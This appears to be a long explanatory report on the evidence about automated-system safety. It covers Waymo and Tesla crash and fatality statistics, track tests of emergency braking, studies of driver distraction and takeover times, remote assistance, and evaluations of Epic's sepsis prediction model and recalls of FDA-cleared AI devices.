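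The right benchmark depends on the purpose. The average driver is the right comparison for estimating how many injuries a city would avoid if robotaxis replaced a typical mix of drivers. A careful driver deciding whether to take a robotaxi home needs a comparison with careful drivers, which these studies don't provide. They also don't establish how Waymo compares with professional taxi drivers.

Robotaxis also often drive empty, so there may be nobody inside to hurt. Waymo replies that its injury count includes people outside the car, and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard. This is persuasive for crashes per mile, but carrying passengers also requires empty driving. In California, Waymo drove nearly half its miles without a passenger, so each passenger mile took almost two miles of driving. Compared with people driving themselves, an 82% reduction per mile becomes a reduction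 of about two-thirds per passenger mile. The adjustment is smaller in a comparison with human taxi drivers, who also cover empty miles between fares.

The software changes every few weeks, but the published rates cover all driving since the service began, which could mask the effect of a bad update. The newest driving is a large enough share of the total that its crash rate can be roughly estimated separately. Waymo reported 82% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark over some 170 million miles, up to December 2025. Six months and about 100 million miles later, the figure was still 82%. If the benchmark stayed about the same, the reduction over those 100 million miles alone must have been between about 81% and 83%. The school-bus fault appeared in August 2025 and the cars entered construction zones the following spring, but neither visibly affected the overall injury rate.

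### Why Tesla's figures measure something else

Tesla has published figures for miles driven per crash with its driver assistance. These cannot be compared with Waymo's crash rates, because Tesla drivers are supposed to catch the software's mistakes before anyone gets hurt.

Human supervision can make a driver-assistance system look much safer than it is. Suppose a system would crash once every 20,000 miles if left alone, and the human behind the wheel prevents 99% of those crashes. The car then crashes once every 2 million miles. By the IIHS figures, human drivers have a police-reported crash about once every 246,000 miles, so the supervised car crashes about one-eighth as often as a human driver. Without the supervisor, it would crash about twelve times as often. Outsiders cannot tell from crash records alone how much of the safety comes from the software and how much from the human. They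 would also need to know how often drivers stepped in and what would have happened otherwise.

Driving conditions differ as well. People often use driver assistance on freeways, which have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, and they can switch it off when a situation looks difficult. Companies may also define a crash differently, and a count of airbag deployments will be much lower than a count of police reports.

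Supervision does not guarantee a safety benefit either. IIHS (2024) found little evidence in crash and insurance records that partial automation prevents crashes, and its president described such systems as a convenience, like power windows. The clearest data came from BMW and Nissan cars that had been on the road for years, so the result may not apply to Tesla's newer software.

Tesla accounts for most federal crash reports about driver assistance, but *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) attributes this mainly to the number of its cars on the road, so the figure may make Tesla look worse than it is. Tesla's robotaxis are comparable with Waymo's, but figures for their mileage are again missing.

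Crash rates can differ greatly between companies that seem to offer the same service. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared crash rates, including minor crashes, for early driverless operations in San Francisco. Waymo's cars had 14.1 crashes per million miles, and human Uber drivers had 15.5. Cruise's cars had 58.6 under its pilot permit and 63.9 under its deployment permit. Cruise had driven well under a million miles, so its rates are rough, but the gap is far too wide to be due to chance. Waymo's record is therefore poor evidence that driverless cars in general are safe.

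### Why deaths take so long to count

Waymo cars were involved in three fatal crashes up to August 2026, according to the American law firm Reyes Law. The records it reviewed do not establish that a Waymo caused any of the deaths. In January 2025 a speeding vehicle in San Francisco hit a line of cars stopped at a light, including an empty Waymo, and a passenger in another car died, as Shaban reported for NBC. In September 2025 a motorcyclist in Tempe ran into the back of an empty Waymo that was yielding to a pedestrian, according to Waymo's account in Boing Boing (2025). Another vehicle then struck the motorcyclist and fled. Alvarez (2026) reported the third crash, which happened in Dallas in August 2026, under the headline *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)*.

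Three deaths sound like few. Whether they are few for the distance driven is a statistical question that Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research institute, worked out in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Suppose a fleet has driven *n* miles without a death, and its true death rate is *r* per mile. The formula for Waymo's months without a school-bus citation works here too, with miles in place of weeks: the chance of such a clean record drops to 5% when *rn* is about 3. The highest rate still compatible with the record, at 95% confidence, is therefore

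*r* ≈ 3 / *n*

Kalra and Paddock compared this with a US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To push the upper limit down to the human rate, a fleet needs 3 / 0.0000000109 miles, or about 275 million, without a single death. Every death along the way raises the requirement:

| Deaths so far | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.09 per 100 million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
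| 2 | 578 million |
| 3 | 711 million |

By June 2026 Waymo had driven 271 million miles, almost exactly the distance in the first row. Nobody has shown that a Waymo caused a death, but that isn't enough to pass the test, because the human rate of 1.09 includes every road death, whoever was at fault. A fair comparison that leaves out deaths other drivers caused must leave them out of the human rate too, which would lower the benchmark and increase the distance required.

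Counting every fatal crash is fairer, and Waymo's cars had been in two by June 2026. Two in 271 million miles is a rate of 0.74 per 100 million, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.09 to 2.7, so the true rate could be a tenth of the human death rate or more than twice it. The two rates are also not directly comparable, because the human rate includes rural roads and freeways and counts deaths, while Waymo's counts fatal crashes involving its cars. Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result.

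Small improvements take even longer to prove. For a fleet that is truly 20% safer than human drivers, the expected saving in deaths is 0.2*rn*, where *r* is now the human rate. The saving stands out from random variation when

0.2*rn* > 1.645 × √(0.8*rn*)

This requires about 5 billion miles, over which about 54 deaths would be expected at the human drivers' rate. Waymo drove about 51 million miles in the second quarter of 2026, so it would need more than 20 years at that pace. A larger fleet would cover the distance sooner, but Waymo would have to expand before anyone had the proof.

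Serious injuries are a useful substitute for deaths in measuring safety because they are far more common. On that measure, the evidence for Waymo is already strong. A car that avoids most serious injuries probably also avoids most deaths, especially since robotaxis do not speed or drive drunk, two major causes of fatal crashes. Waymo also reconstructed fatal human crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash and 82% when it replaced the other driver. However, Waymo ran the test itself, and simulations of past human crashes do not include the mistakes that only software makes, such as dragging a person after a collision.

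### Deploying early or waiting

If proving that driverless cars are safe takes billions of miles of driving, someone has to decide whether to allow them before that proof exists. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Kalra and David Groves, also of RAND, compared allowing the cars once they are slightly safer than human drivers with waiting years for much safer ones. In their models, allowing them earlier generally saved more lives.

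As a hypothetical example, suppose driverless cars could replace driving that now causes 1,000 deaths a year in one country. If the country waits ten years and then allows cars that are 90% safer, it saves 900 lives a year from the eleventh year on. If it starts now with cars that are 10% safer, it saves 100 lives a year from the first year, and the cars may improve sooner because they gain experience on the road.

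| Invented policy | Lives saved in 20 years |
|---|---|
| Wait ten years, then start at 90% safer | 9,000 |
| Start now at 10% safer, reach 50% after five years and 90% after ten | 12,000 |
| Start now at 10% safer, but lose public trust and stop from year 4 to year 13, then return at 90% | 6,600 |

Even if engineers learned nothing from early experience, starting early would still save 1,000 more lives than waiting, because a 10% reduction in deaths for ten years is better than no reduction. The cars would only have to be safer than the drivers they replace.

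In the statement *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, the chief executive of GHSA, the association of state highway safety offices, argues that people have expected driverless cars to be flawless while quietly accepting the deaths that human drivers cause.

One reply, in the third row of the table, is that a few terrible crashes could turn the public or regulators against the technology and delay the safer versions. This is a realistic worry, because Cruise lost its driverless permits after one crash. But the backlash against Cruise did not stop the industry, since Waymo kept operating in San Francisco.

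More seriously, nobody can check whether a new system is 10% safer. By the formula above, showing this from deaths would take about 22 billion miles. Regulators could use injury crashes instead, which would take about 65 million miles, but that is still more than Waymo had driven without a driver by the end of January 2025. In practice, a rule that allows systems once they are modestly safer would therefore allow systems that their makers believe are modestly safer. On the San Francisco figures, Cruise's cars were crashing several times as often as Uber drivers while the company was carrying passengers.

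The number of crashes avoided also depends on which trips the cars replace. Waymo argues that its service could only increase crashes overall if it raised total driving by more than 80%. The arithmetic is wrong, and the threshold is too low where the cars replace human driving. With 82% fewer injury crashes per mile, they could drive more than five miles for every human mile they replaced before injury crashes increased. But a robotaxi trip that replaces a train ride replaces no human driving, so it adds a small risk from the first mile.

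Even if driverless cars reduce total deaths, there is a moral objection that they will kill some people who would have survived with a human driver and who never agreed to that trade-off. Most people accept this trade-off for vaccines and seat belts, which occasionally kill someone who would otherwise have lived. It is harder to accept when a company profits and could have fixed a known fault first. The RAND argument supports allowing a safer system on the road, but it doesn't justify leaving a fault in it.

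Much of this dispute is out of date for Waymo on city streets. Its injury record is far better than "modestly safer", and a ban there would probably cause more injuries than it prevented. The dispute matters more for freeways and for companies that don't publish their mileage.

### How few injuries and repeated violations fit together

During the period when Waymo's cars had an injury rate 82% below the human benchmark, they also passed stopped school buses and drove into closed freeway lanes. Both can be true because an average over all miles gives very little information about rare situations.

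Suppose one mile in 10,000 involves some unusual situation, and a robotaxi is 100 times as dangerous as a human driver there. In all other miles it has 18% of the human injury rate. Its overall rate, as a share of the human one, is

0.9999 × 0.18 + 0.0001 × 100 = 0.19

The reduction falls from 82% to 81%, a change smaller than the uncertainty in Waymo's figures. Researchers who looked only at the overall rate would miss the problem, even though a child who meets a robotaxi in that situation faces 100 times the usual risk.

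Violations also seldom end in a crash. Suppose each of the 24 known entries into closed freeway lanes in 2026 had a 1% chance of injuring somebody. The expected total would be 0.24 injury crashes, compared with the 841 that Waymo says its cars avoided. The entries are far too few to affect the rate. Road workers still have good reason to object to them, because avoiding injuries at intersections doesn't protect a crew working in a closed lane.

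Some harms never enter the crash data. *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that safety advocates consider the data incomplete. The ambulance delay of 40 minutes during the San Francisco blackout does not count as a crash, even if it harmed the patient. Waymo counts a collision when a driver hits one of its stopped cars, but not when two other cars collide while steering around it, because its own car made no contact. Police data on human drivers have the same gap, but it matters more for robotaxis because a shared failure can stop dozens of them in traffic at once.

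## Experiments on perception and human supervision

Crash rates rarely show why a car failed. An experimenter can stage a dangerous situation, repeat it, and change one thing at a time, such as the headlights or the number of cars one person has to watch. But staged situations can differ from real ones. A test dummy crosses at a set speed, and volunteers know somebody is recording them.

### Pedestrians in the dark

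Much of the public testing of perception uses ordinary cars with automatic emergency braking (AEB), which brakes when it detects an imminent collision. Most of these cars have cameras and radar but no lidar, so their results are a poor guide to robotaxi perception.

On the road, automatic emergency braking that recognizes pedestrians cuts pedestrian crashes by 27%, according to IIHS's *Advanced driver assistance*. But Autoblog (2022) reports that IIHS found no benefit at night, when about three-quarters of US pedestrian deaths occur. IIHS then ran cars on a dark track toward an adult dummy that either crossed the road or walked along it. In IIHS's *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake*, most cars with the second-best rating, "advanced", avoided the dummy at 12 and 25 mph with their high beams on. Most struggled with low beams. None avoided the dummy when driving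 at 37 mph as it walked along the road.

The car, the dummy and the speed stayed the same while the light changed, so poor lighting must explain at least part of the problem. It would be hard to isolate the effect of the headlights as clearly from crash records.

Clothing that makes people easier for drivers to see does not necessarily make them easier for software to detect. The American motoring club AAA sent a robotic pedestrian across the path of four cars, and AASHTO Journal reports mixed results when the robot wore high-visibility clothing. The test was small, but the result matters because road workers and police officers wear such clothing and often stand where drivers don't expect anyone.

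Cars can also do well in a standard test and fail a variation of it. In November 2026 Automotive Fleet reported on an AAA test of four new models whose automatic emergency braking prevented collisions in standardized intersection scenarios. Three of them crashed when another vehicle turned into their path. Carmakers may have tuned their systems to the standard scenarios, or a turning vehicle may be harder to avoid.

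High speed also limits what collision-avoidance systems can do. IIHS gave the 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E its top rating, "superior", in the nighttime pedestrian test. In early 2024, two Mach-Es using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free driver assistance, hit stationary cars at night at 74.7 and 72.4 mph, killing three people. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) records no braking by driver or system in either crash. The NTSB judged that the cars' collision-avoidance systems probably could not handle approaching a stationary vehicle at highway speed at night. Braking from 74 mph takes about four times the distance needed from 37 mph, the top speed in the IIHS scenarios, so the car has to detect the hazard much farther away.

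IIHS has since made its tests harder. For its 2026 awards, it required better prevention of pedestrian crashes and of higher-speed crashes with other vehicles. Even so, 63 vehicles qualified, up from 48 at the same point a year earlier.

Weather is harder to test than darkness. Darkness comes every night, but researchers can't reproduce the same natural fog on a test track, and artificial rain or fog may not scatter light and laser pulses quite as natural rain or fog does.

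Researchers have also shown that small, deliberate changes to a road sign can make a neural network misread it. Many of these experiments test only the image classifier. A self-driving car photographs the sign many times as it approaches and may have the same information on its map, so one misread image does not necessarily lead to a driving error.

### The Chinese highway test

In July 2025 Dongchedi, the car-media arm of TikTok's owner ByteDance, worked with the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV to run an unusually large test of driver assistance. Dongchedi closed a highway for several days and staged dangerous situations for 36 cars, according to Electrek's *Chinese real-world self-driving test* (2025). Most of the cars did badly, though Tesla's Model 3 and Model X each passed five of the six scenarios, according to Profit's *Tesla beats Chinese rivals in assisted driving test* (2025).

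The 216 in Electrek's headline is probably the number of runs, not crashes. If 36 cars each drive six scenarios once, they make 216 runs, and the two Teslas alone passed ten of them.

Each car ran each scenario only once, so luck could have affected the ranking. If all 36 cars had a 50% chance of passing each run, about four would still have passed five or more. But Electrek's *Tesla tops 2nd Chinese self-driving test, with deadly results from some brands* reports that Tesla also came out ahead in Dongchedi's later test of city driving, which makes luck a less likely explanation for its result.

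Critics complained that Dongchedi had not controlled the conditions well enough, and some alleged human interference or blocked sensors, according to iChongqing. Dongchedi replied that the results applied only to the specific scenarios tested. That limitation applies to any track test, but it makes the ranking that made this one famous less meaningful.

Tesla did much worse in a European test that also took the driver into account. Euro NCAP, which rates new cars for safety, examines how well a system drives and, according to its *Assisted Driving gradings*, how it keeps the driver engaged. In its 2025 tests of nine cars, Tesla's Model S did well on safety backup and poorly on assistance competence, according to Autonomous Vehicle International. Euro NCAP also objected, in *Kia, Porsche, Renault, and Toyota raise the standard for Assisted Driving systems*, that the name Autopilot and Tesla's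 marketing mislead buyers about what the system can do. The models and software differed from those in China, so the two results don't contradict each other. A system can be good at avoiding staged crashes and still leave its driver badly prepared for a crash it can't avoid.

### Better assistance, less attention

IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AgeLab lent cars to volunteers for a month and recorded their behavior. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025) studied 29 people in a Volvo S90 and compared each person's behavior with and without Pilot Assist, which steers and keeps a set distance from the car ahead.

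*Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (IIHS, 2024) describes three groups of drivers who used Pilot Assist, a partial automation system, over a month. All three groups ate, groomed themselves or used electronics more often with the system on. Two groups became more distracted in the second half of the month. Throughout the month, the third group, who drove a lot on highways, were distracted more than 30% of the time they used the system.

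Comparing each volunteer with themselves rules out the explanation that careless people are more likely to use automation. But the volunteers chose when to switch it on. Someone who wants to answer a message may turn on Pilot Assist first. In that case, the system did not cause the wish to use the phone, though it may have made using it feel safe. Randomly assigning the system for each trip would separate its effect from that of the driver's existing wish to use the phone.

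In the companion study, 14 people who had never used such a system drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for more than 12,000 miles with Autopilot on. The car checked their attention only through a sensor in the steering wheel. It gave 3,858 warnings, about one every three miles. In about half of them, the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but was apparently not moving it enough.

The drivers quickly learned how to stop the warnings, but they did not become more attentive. From the first week to the fourth, the rate of initial reminders rose by 26%, while the rate of escalated warnings fell by 64%. Over the same period, drivers became more likely to look away, do other things and take both hands off the wheel around the time of the warnings. Drivers also varied a lot, and one driver caused 12 of the 16 cases in which Autopilot locked the driver out for the rest of the trip.

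The Ford crashes exposed a similar weakness in cameras that watch the driver's eyes, even though these should be harder to fool. A brief glance at the road reset the timer for distraction warnings. If a system warns after five seconds of looking away, a driver who repeatedly looks at a screen for four and a half seconds and then at the road for half a second is looking away 90% of the time but never gets a warning. In San Antonio, the Ford driver had repeatedly looked away from the road, with only brief glances back. The NTSB therefore wants monitoring systems to evaluate glances over a longer period. It also found that Ford's camera could not distinguish a driver watching the road from one looking at a phone held in the same line of sight.

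These were ordinary customers, but their behavior closely resembles that of the Uber operator in Tempe, whose job was to watch the road.

### How long people take to resume control

A Level 3 system lets the driver look away and requests a takeover when it reaches its limits. Researchers measure takeover time from that request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 papers on the subject. In one analysis of 520 cases from the literature, takeover time averaged 2.72 seconds, but the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

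Traffic explains some of the variation. In an experiment by Körber and colleagues that the review summarizes, young drivers took 2.58 seconds to take over control in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. A driver in heavy traffic has to work out where the other cars are before deciding what to do. Talking on the phone added only 0.1 to 0.4 seconds.

Designers who plan for the average will leave slower drivers without enough time. Takeover times usually have a long tail of slow responses. If the heavy-traffic times followed a log-normal distribution, a common choice for such data, one driver in twenty would need more than 5.7 seconds. A car traveling at 100 km/h (62 mph) covers 98 meters in the average time and 158 meters in 5.7 seconds.

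A driver who gets a request to take over long before any visible danger may think it is a false alarm, so giving everyone much more time does not fully solve the problem. Liang and colleagues propose that the car predict how long its current driver will need and add a buffer. The prediction must be accurate for a particular person at a particular moment, which is hard when even the averages vary so much.

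Takeover times measured in a laboratory may not match those on the road. For *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), researchers at Delft University of Technology put people in a driving simulator and gave them a memory task while the car drove itself. Each participant received nine takeover requests, each 30 to 60 seconds after the automation started. The random timing kept them from predicting the exact moment, but they knew a request would come within a minute. A driver on a motorway might wait hours for a request and may be drowsy by then.

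The available road figures show faster takeovers, with an average time of only 1.14 seconds across 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers. Presumably many of those drivers were test staff whose job was to watch the road, so their times are a poor guide to how long a customer watching a film would need.

With driver assistance, there may be no takeover request, and the driver has to notice the problem. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) covers 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers on real roads. Removing planned turns, lane changes and stops at lights left 6,206. In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver acted before the system switched off.

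The measure of danger was time to collision, the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing in on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5% of these, the shortest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the system switched off than in the five seconds before. Where the driver braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the handover.

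This does not prove that the humans made things worse, because the time to collision would fall whoever was in control if nobody braked. For example, a 30-meter gap closing at 6 meters per second leaves 5 seconds to collision, which falls to 3.8 after 1.2 seconds without braking. Judging the humans would require knowing what the system would have done in those same seconds. The finding still gives engineers a good reason to keep collision warnings and emergency braking active after a handover. The drivers are unlikely to be typical, since the recordings came from users of openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, and some had contributed their own drives.

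### One remote assistant, several cars

Remote assistants face a similar problem, except that they may have to understand several traffic situations at once. *Introducing ROADS* (2025) compared ways for a remote operator to help automated vehicles past road works, with one to four requests open at once. Requests went unattended for the shortest time with one open and the longest with four. Operators also differed most from one another with four requests, so a company that sets staffing by average performance will overload some operators.

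The type of help also mattered. As requests increased, performance changed less with a concept called path planning than with one in which operators worked on the vehicle's trajectory. The researchers concluded that automating manual steps can let one person handle more vehicles.

The earlier hypothetical blackout example, with 1,000 cars and 20 assistants, assumed that every answer took 30 seconds however busy the staff were. If handling several requests at once raised this to 45 seconds, the average wait would grow from 18.5 minutes to almost 31. Assistants therefore need to help the most urgent cars first. *FleetAgent* (2026) proposes software that uses short messages from the vehicles to identify which are likely to need an operator and to explain what they plan to do.

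*FleetAgent* also notes that most earlier research on remote operation concerned real-time control, where network delay is a central problem. At 25 mph, a car moves more than 3 meters during a 0.3-second delay, so a person steering by video sees the view from a position the car has already left. Remote assistance largely avoids this problem because the onboard software keeps steering.

A remote operator's answer can arrive after the scene has changed, or be wrong from the start, as when a remote worker told a Waymo in Austin that a school bus had no active signals. Experiments that measure only how quickly operators respond will miss wrong answers. A useful test would show people camera images of stopped buses, some with faint or partly hidden lights, and measure how often they answer wrongly as the workload rises. A car could also compare each answer with its own sensor data and stay stopped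 when they conflict.

### Waymo's modeled driver

Some experiments replace the human with a computer model. When Waymo claims that an attentive driver would have hit a pedestrian harder than its car did, it relies on a simulation of the event with a modeled human driving. It has used a model called NIEON, short for "non-impaired with eyes on the conflict", which represents a sober driver who is always looking at the danger.

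The simulation places the model in the same situation as the robotaxi. After a delay, the model brakes harder and harder at a steady rate until it reaches a maximum, and it can also steer away. Waymo then compares whether each driver collides and whether the collision would cause an injury. The delay is the critical part. According to *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022), it follows a straight line:

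response time = *b* + *m* × ramp-up time

Ramp-up time is how long the danger takes to become obvious. It is short when somebody runs out from behind a van and long when a car ahead gradually slows. Raising or lowering *b* makes the model resemble a slower or faster part of the human population.

Small changes in the delay can decide the result. Suppose a pedestrian appears 16 meters ahead of a car going 25 mph, and the driver brakes at 7 meters per second squared, with full force from the start for simplicity:

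| Response time | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | Stops 1.5 meters short |
| 0.8 seconds | Hits the pedestrian at 11 mph |
| 1.1 seconds | Hits the pedestrian at 19 mph |

All three delays are plausible for an attentive person, so a single impact speed for an attentive driver sounds more precise than it is. Waymo could give a range instead.

The NIEON model has a basis in evidence because Waymo's researchers fitted its response times to those of real drivers who had their eyes on the road when a conflict began. Predicting response times in conflicts not used in the fitting would be a stricter check. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), a survey that compares NIEON with reference drivers from the United Nations and Japan, accepts it as a usable benchmark and calls it pioneering because it covers steering as well as braking.

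NIEON is also a higher standard than the average driver, so it partly provides the comparison with careful people that critics want, though only for individual events, not crash rates.

The survey says a reference driver should be competent, and also careful enough to perceive risk in time. NIEON's main weakness is that it tests competence only after a conflict has begun, so it doesn't answer NHTSA's question about earlier caution in the Santa Monica collision. Waymo also chooses the model's settings and runs the simulations. Outsiders could check both if Waymo published the settings and the recorded motion for each disputed crash.

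### Does supervised automation reduce crashes?

Experiments and road data agree well only for automatic emergency braking (AEB). Cars with AEB stop for obstacles on the track, and IIHS found that the systems cut rear-end crashes on real roads by half. In track tests, AEB also struggles with pedestrians in the dark, which fits its lack of benefit for pedestrians at night on real roads.

The picture is less clear for driver assistance. These systems keep a longer distance from the car ahead, which should prevent crashes. They also encourage distraction, which should cause them. Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, looked for the net effect in police crash reports. The Nissan Rogue at first seemed to show a benefit from ProPILOT Assist, Nissan's version of the technology, compared with Rogues that had only the crash-avoidance features:

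| Type of crash | Freeways and similar roads | Roads with limits up to 35 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 26% lower | 43% lower |
| Lane departure | 25% lower | 31% lower |

But drivers would seldom use ProPILOT on slow roads, where the crash reductions were even larger, so something else about the cars or their owners must explain much of the difference. Better headlights may be one factor, since Rogues with ProPILOT generally had them and lane-departure crashes on freeways fell most in the dark. For BMW's system, Cicchino found no significant benefit over lane-departure prevention alone.

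The distraction seen in the experiments would be expected to cause more crashes, but the road data don't show an increase. Adaptive cruise control may offset the distraction by keeping a longer following distance. Insurance claims offer slight support for this. IIHS reports that BMW and Mini cars with adaptive cruise control had 25% fewer claims for damage to other vehicles, compared with 13% fewer for cars with only collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Adding lane centering brought no further significant reduction, and the Nissans showed no extra benefit from adaptive cruise control or lane centering.

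The road data could also be too coarse to detect an effect. Neither the police reports nor the claims record whether the system was on. If drivers used it for a fifth of their freeway miles and it prevented a fifth of the crashes in those miles, their freeway crashes would fall by only 4%. A harmful effect of the same size would be just as hard to detect.

Senior people at IIHS still describe the technology differently. Its president, David Harkey, said in WTOP News' *New driver-assist, self-driving tech promising, but complete safety data still years out* (2026) that such systems "can also have a positive safety benefit". Jessica Jermakian, who leads its vehicle research, said in Motor1's *The IIHS Tells Us Which Driver Aids Actually Work*, "We don't see a benefit from that type of technology." Harkey may have meant what the systems could achieve, while Jermakian was describing the data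 so far.

Researchers need records of when each system was on, during ordinary trips as well as crashes, to find out whether newer systems do better. After the Ford crashes, the NTSB found that no federal rule requires cars to record this data and that NHTSA's records of crashes involving these systems are probably incomplete.

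## Evidence from medicine and aviation

Hospitals store their software's predictions and what later happened to each patient, so researchers can check a medical system far more easily than a robotaxi. Researchers can also choose at random which patients the system is used for. As with driver assistance, a human usually remains responsible for the decision.

### A sepsis warning at Michigan Medicine

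Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body damages its own organs in response to an infection. Patients are more likely to survive if they get antibiotics and fluids quickly. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records to many American hospitals, released the Epic Sepsis Model. It updates each patient's risk score every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it before outsiders had properly evaluated it.

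*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the scores from Epic's sepsis model with the outcomes of 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them. The model's area under the curve was 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1.

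With alerts set to go off at a score of 6, the model missed 1,709 cases, or 67%. For a ward that admits 1,000 such patients, the figures work out roughly as follows:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 22 | 159 |
| No alert | 44 | 775 |

Staff would have to check about eight patients to find one real case of sepsis. A patient without an alert would still have a 5.4% chance of sepsis, compared with 6.6% for all patients, so the absence of an alert would be almost no reassurance.

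Doctors were also already treating most of the sepsis patients the model flagged. Of those 843 patients, only 183 had not received timely antibiotics, or about 5 on the ward of 1,000. An alert might have helped these 5 if staff picked them out from the 176 other patients with alerts.

Epic replied that other hospitals had done better with the same model. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Accuracy of Epic's sepsis model faces scrutiny*, the company cited published results in which the odds of dying from sepsis fell by 44% and patients received antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner. The two sides also defined sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a member of the research team accepted that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but considered its definition, based only on billing codes, too imprecise to be clinically meaningful.

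An inaccurate alarm can still help if someone is assigned to respond to it. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, describes a randomized trial of 598 emergency patients with sepsis. A warning in the health record, combined with an automatic message to a pharmacist, cut the median wait for antibiotics from 3.0 to 2.3 hours. Much of that reduction may be due to the message to the pharmacist.

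*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) examined a subtler weakness in the original model. The model seemed accurate when the evaluation included predictions made after a patient had received tests or treatment for sepsis (University of Michigan, *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, 2024). By then, clinicians already suspected sepsis. The model even used antibiotics as an input, so part of what it "predicted" was a doctor's earlier decision.

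### The revised sepsis model

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can retrain on their own patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four American health systems. The area under the curve ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version at the same sites, so the 2021 results describe the current model poorly. But more than 100 organizations were still using the old version in August 2025, almost three years after its replacement came out. Waymo, by contrast, can update its whole fleet within weeks, though its updates have not always fixed the problem.

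Most alerts from the new version are still false. If *p* is the share of patients who get sepsis, *s* the share of those cases that the model catches, and *f* the share of other patients it flags by mistake, then

share of alerts that are correct = *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

At MetroHealth in Cleveland, where the model did best, it detected 60% of sepsis cases and wrongly flagged only 4% of the other patients. Yet only about one alert in five was correct, because fewer than 2% of patients had sepsis. Any alarm for a rare event has this problem, including drowsy-driver alarms.

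The right alert setting also differs between hospitals. To catch 60% of cases, the hospitals in Michigan had to set the alert at a score of 14, and those in the Emory system in Atlanta at 37. A hospital that copied another's setting could miss many more patients than it expected.

Results also depend on how researchers score the predictions. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a preprint, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the new version in the Boston area without retraining it. The area under the curve was 0.86 when they judged each hospital stay by its highest relevant score. It fell to 0.62 when they judged the predictions hour by hour, as a nurse would see them, and there were 24 false alerts for each correct one. Hospitals often mute a patient's alerts for some hours after the first, which Wong and colleagues recommend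 to reduce the burden on staff. In Boston, muting for eight hours lowered the area under the curve further, to 0.53, barely better than guessing, probably because early false alarms suppressed later correct ones.

The Boston results may be unusually bad because nobody had adapted the model to local patients. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) evaluated a locally trained version at another Massachusetts hospital group and measured 0.84 for predictions over the next eight hours. The share of patients with sepsis ranged from 1.2% to 2.9% across three standard definitions. The choice of definition, which Epic and Michigan disputed, can therefore change the results considerably.

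None of these evaluations of the second version measured whether it saves lives.

### Recalls and injury reports

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears nearly all AI-enabled medical devices through a route called 510(k). A maker can get clearance by showing that its device is similar to one already authorized, and the route doesn't require a prospective trial on patients.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 devices with the FDA's recall records and found 182 recalls, which involved 60 of the devices (6.3%). Wrong diagnoses or measurements were the problem in 109 of the recalls. Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7).

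This suggests that clinical testing catches faults, but the study could not prove it, since devices without such testing may differ in other ways. For example, publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices and accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push such companies to launch early. Another possible reason is that large companies sell more units, so more people can notice a fault.

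About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the figure for 510(k) devices in general. Only 3.4% of all the devices had a recall in their first year, so the 43% is not a device's risk of recall. Many of the devices were also new, and one cleared in 2023 could not have had a late recall before the study ended in November 2024. The count also leaves out software updates that makers did not label as recalls, so it may miss faults that companies fixed in routine releases.

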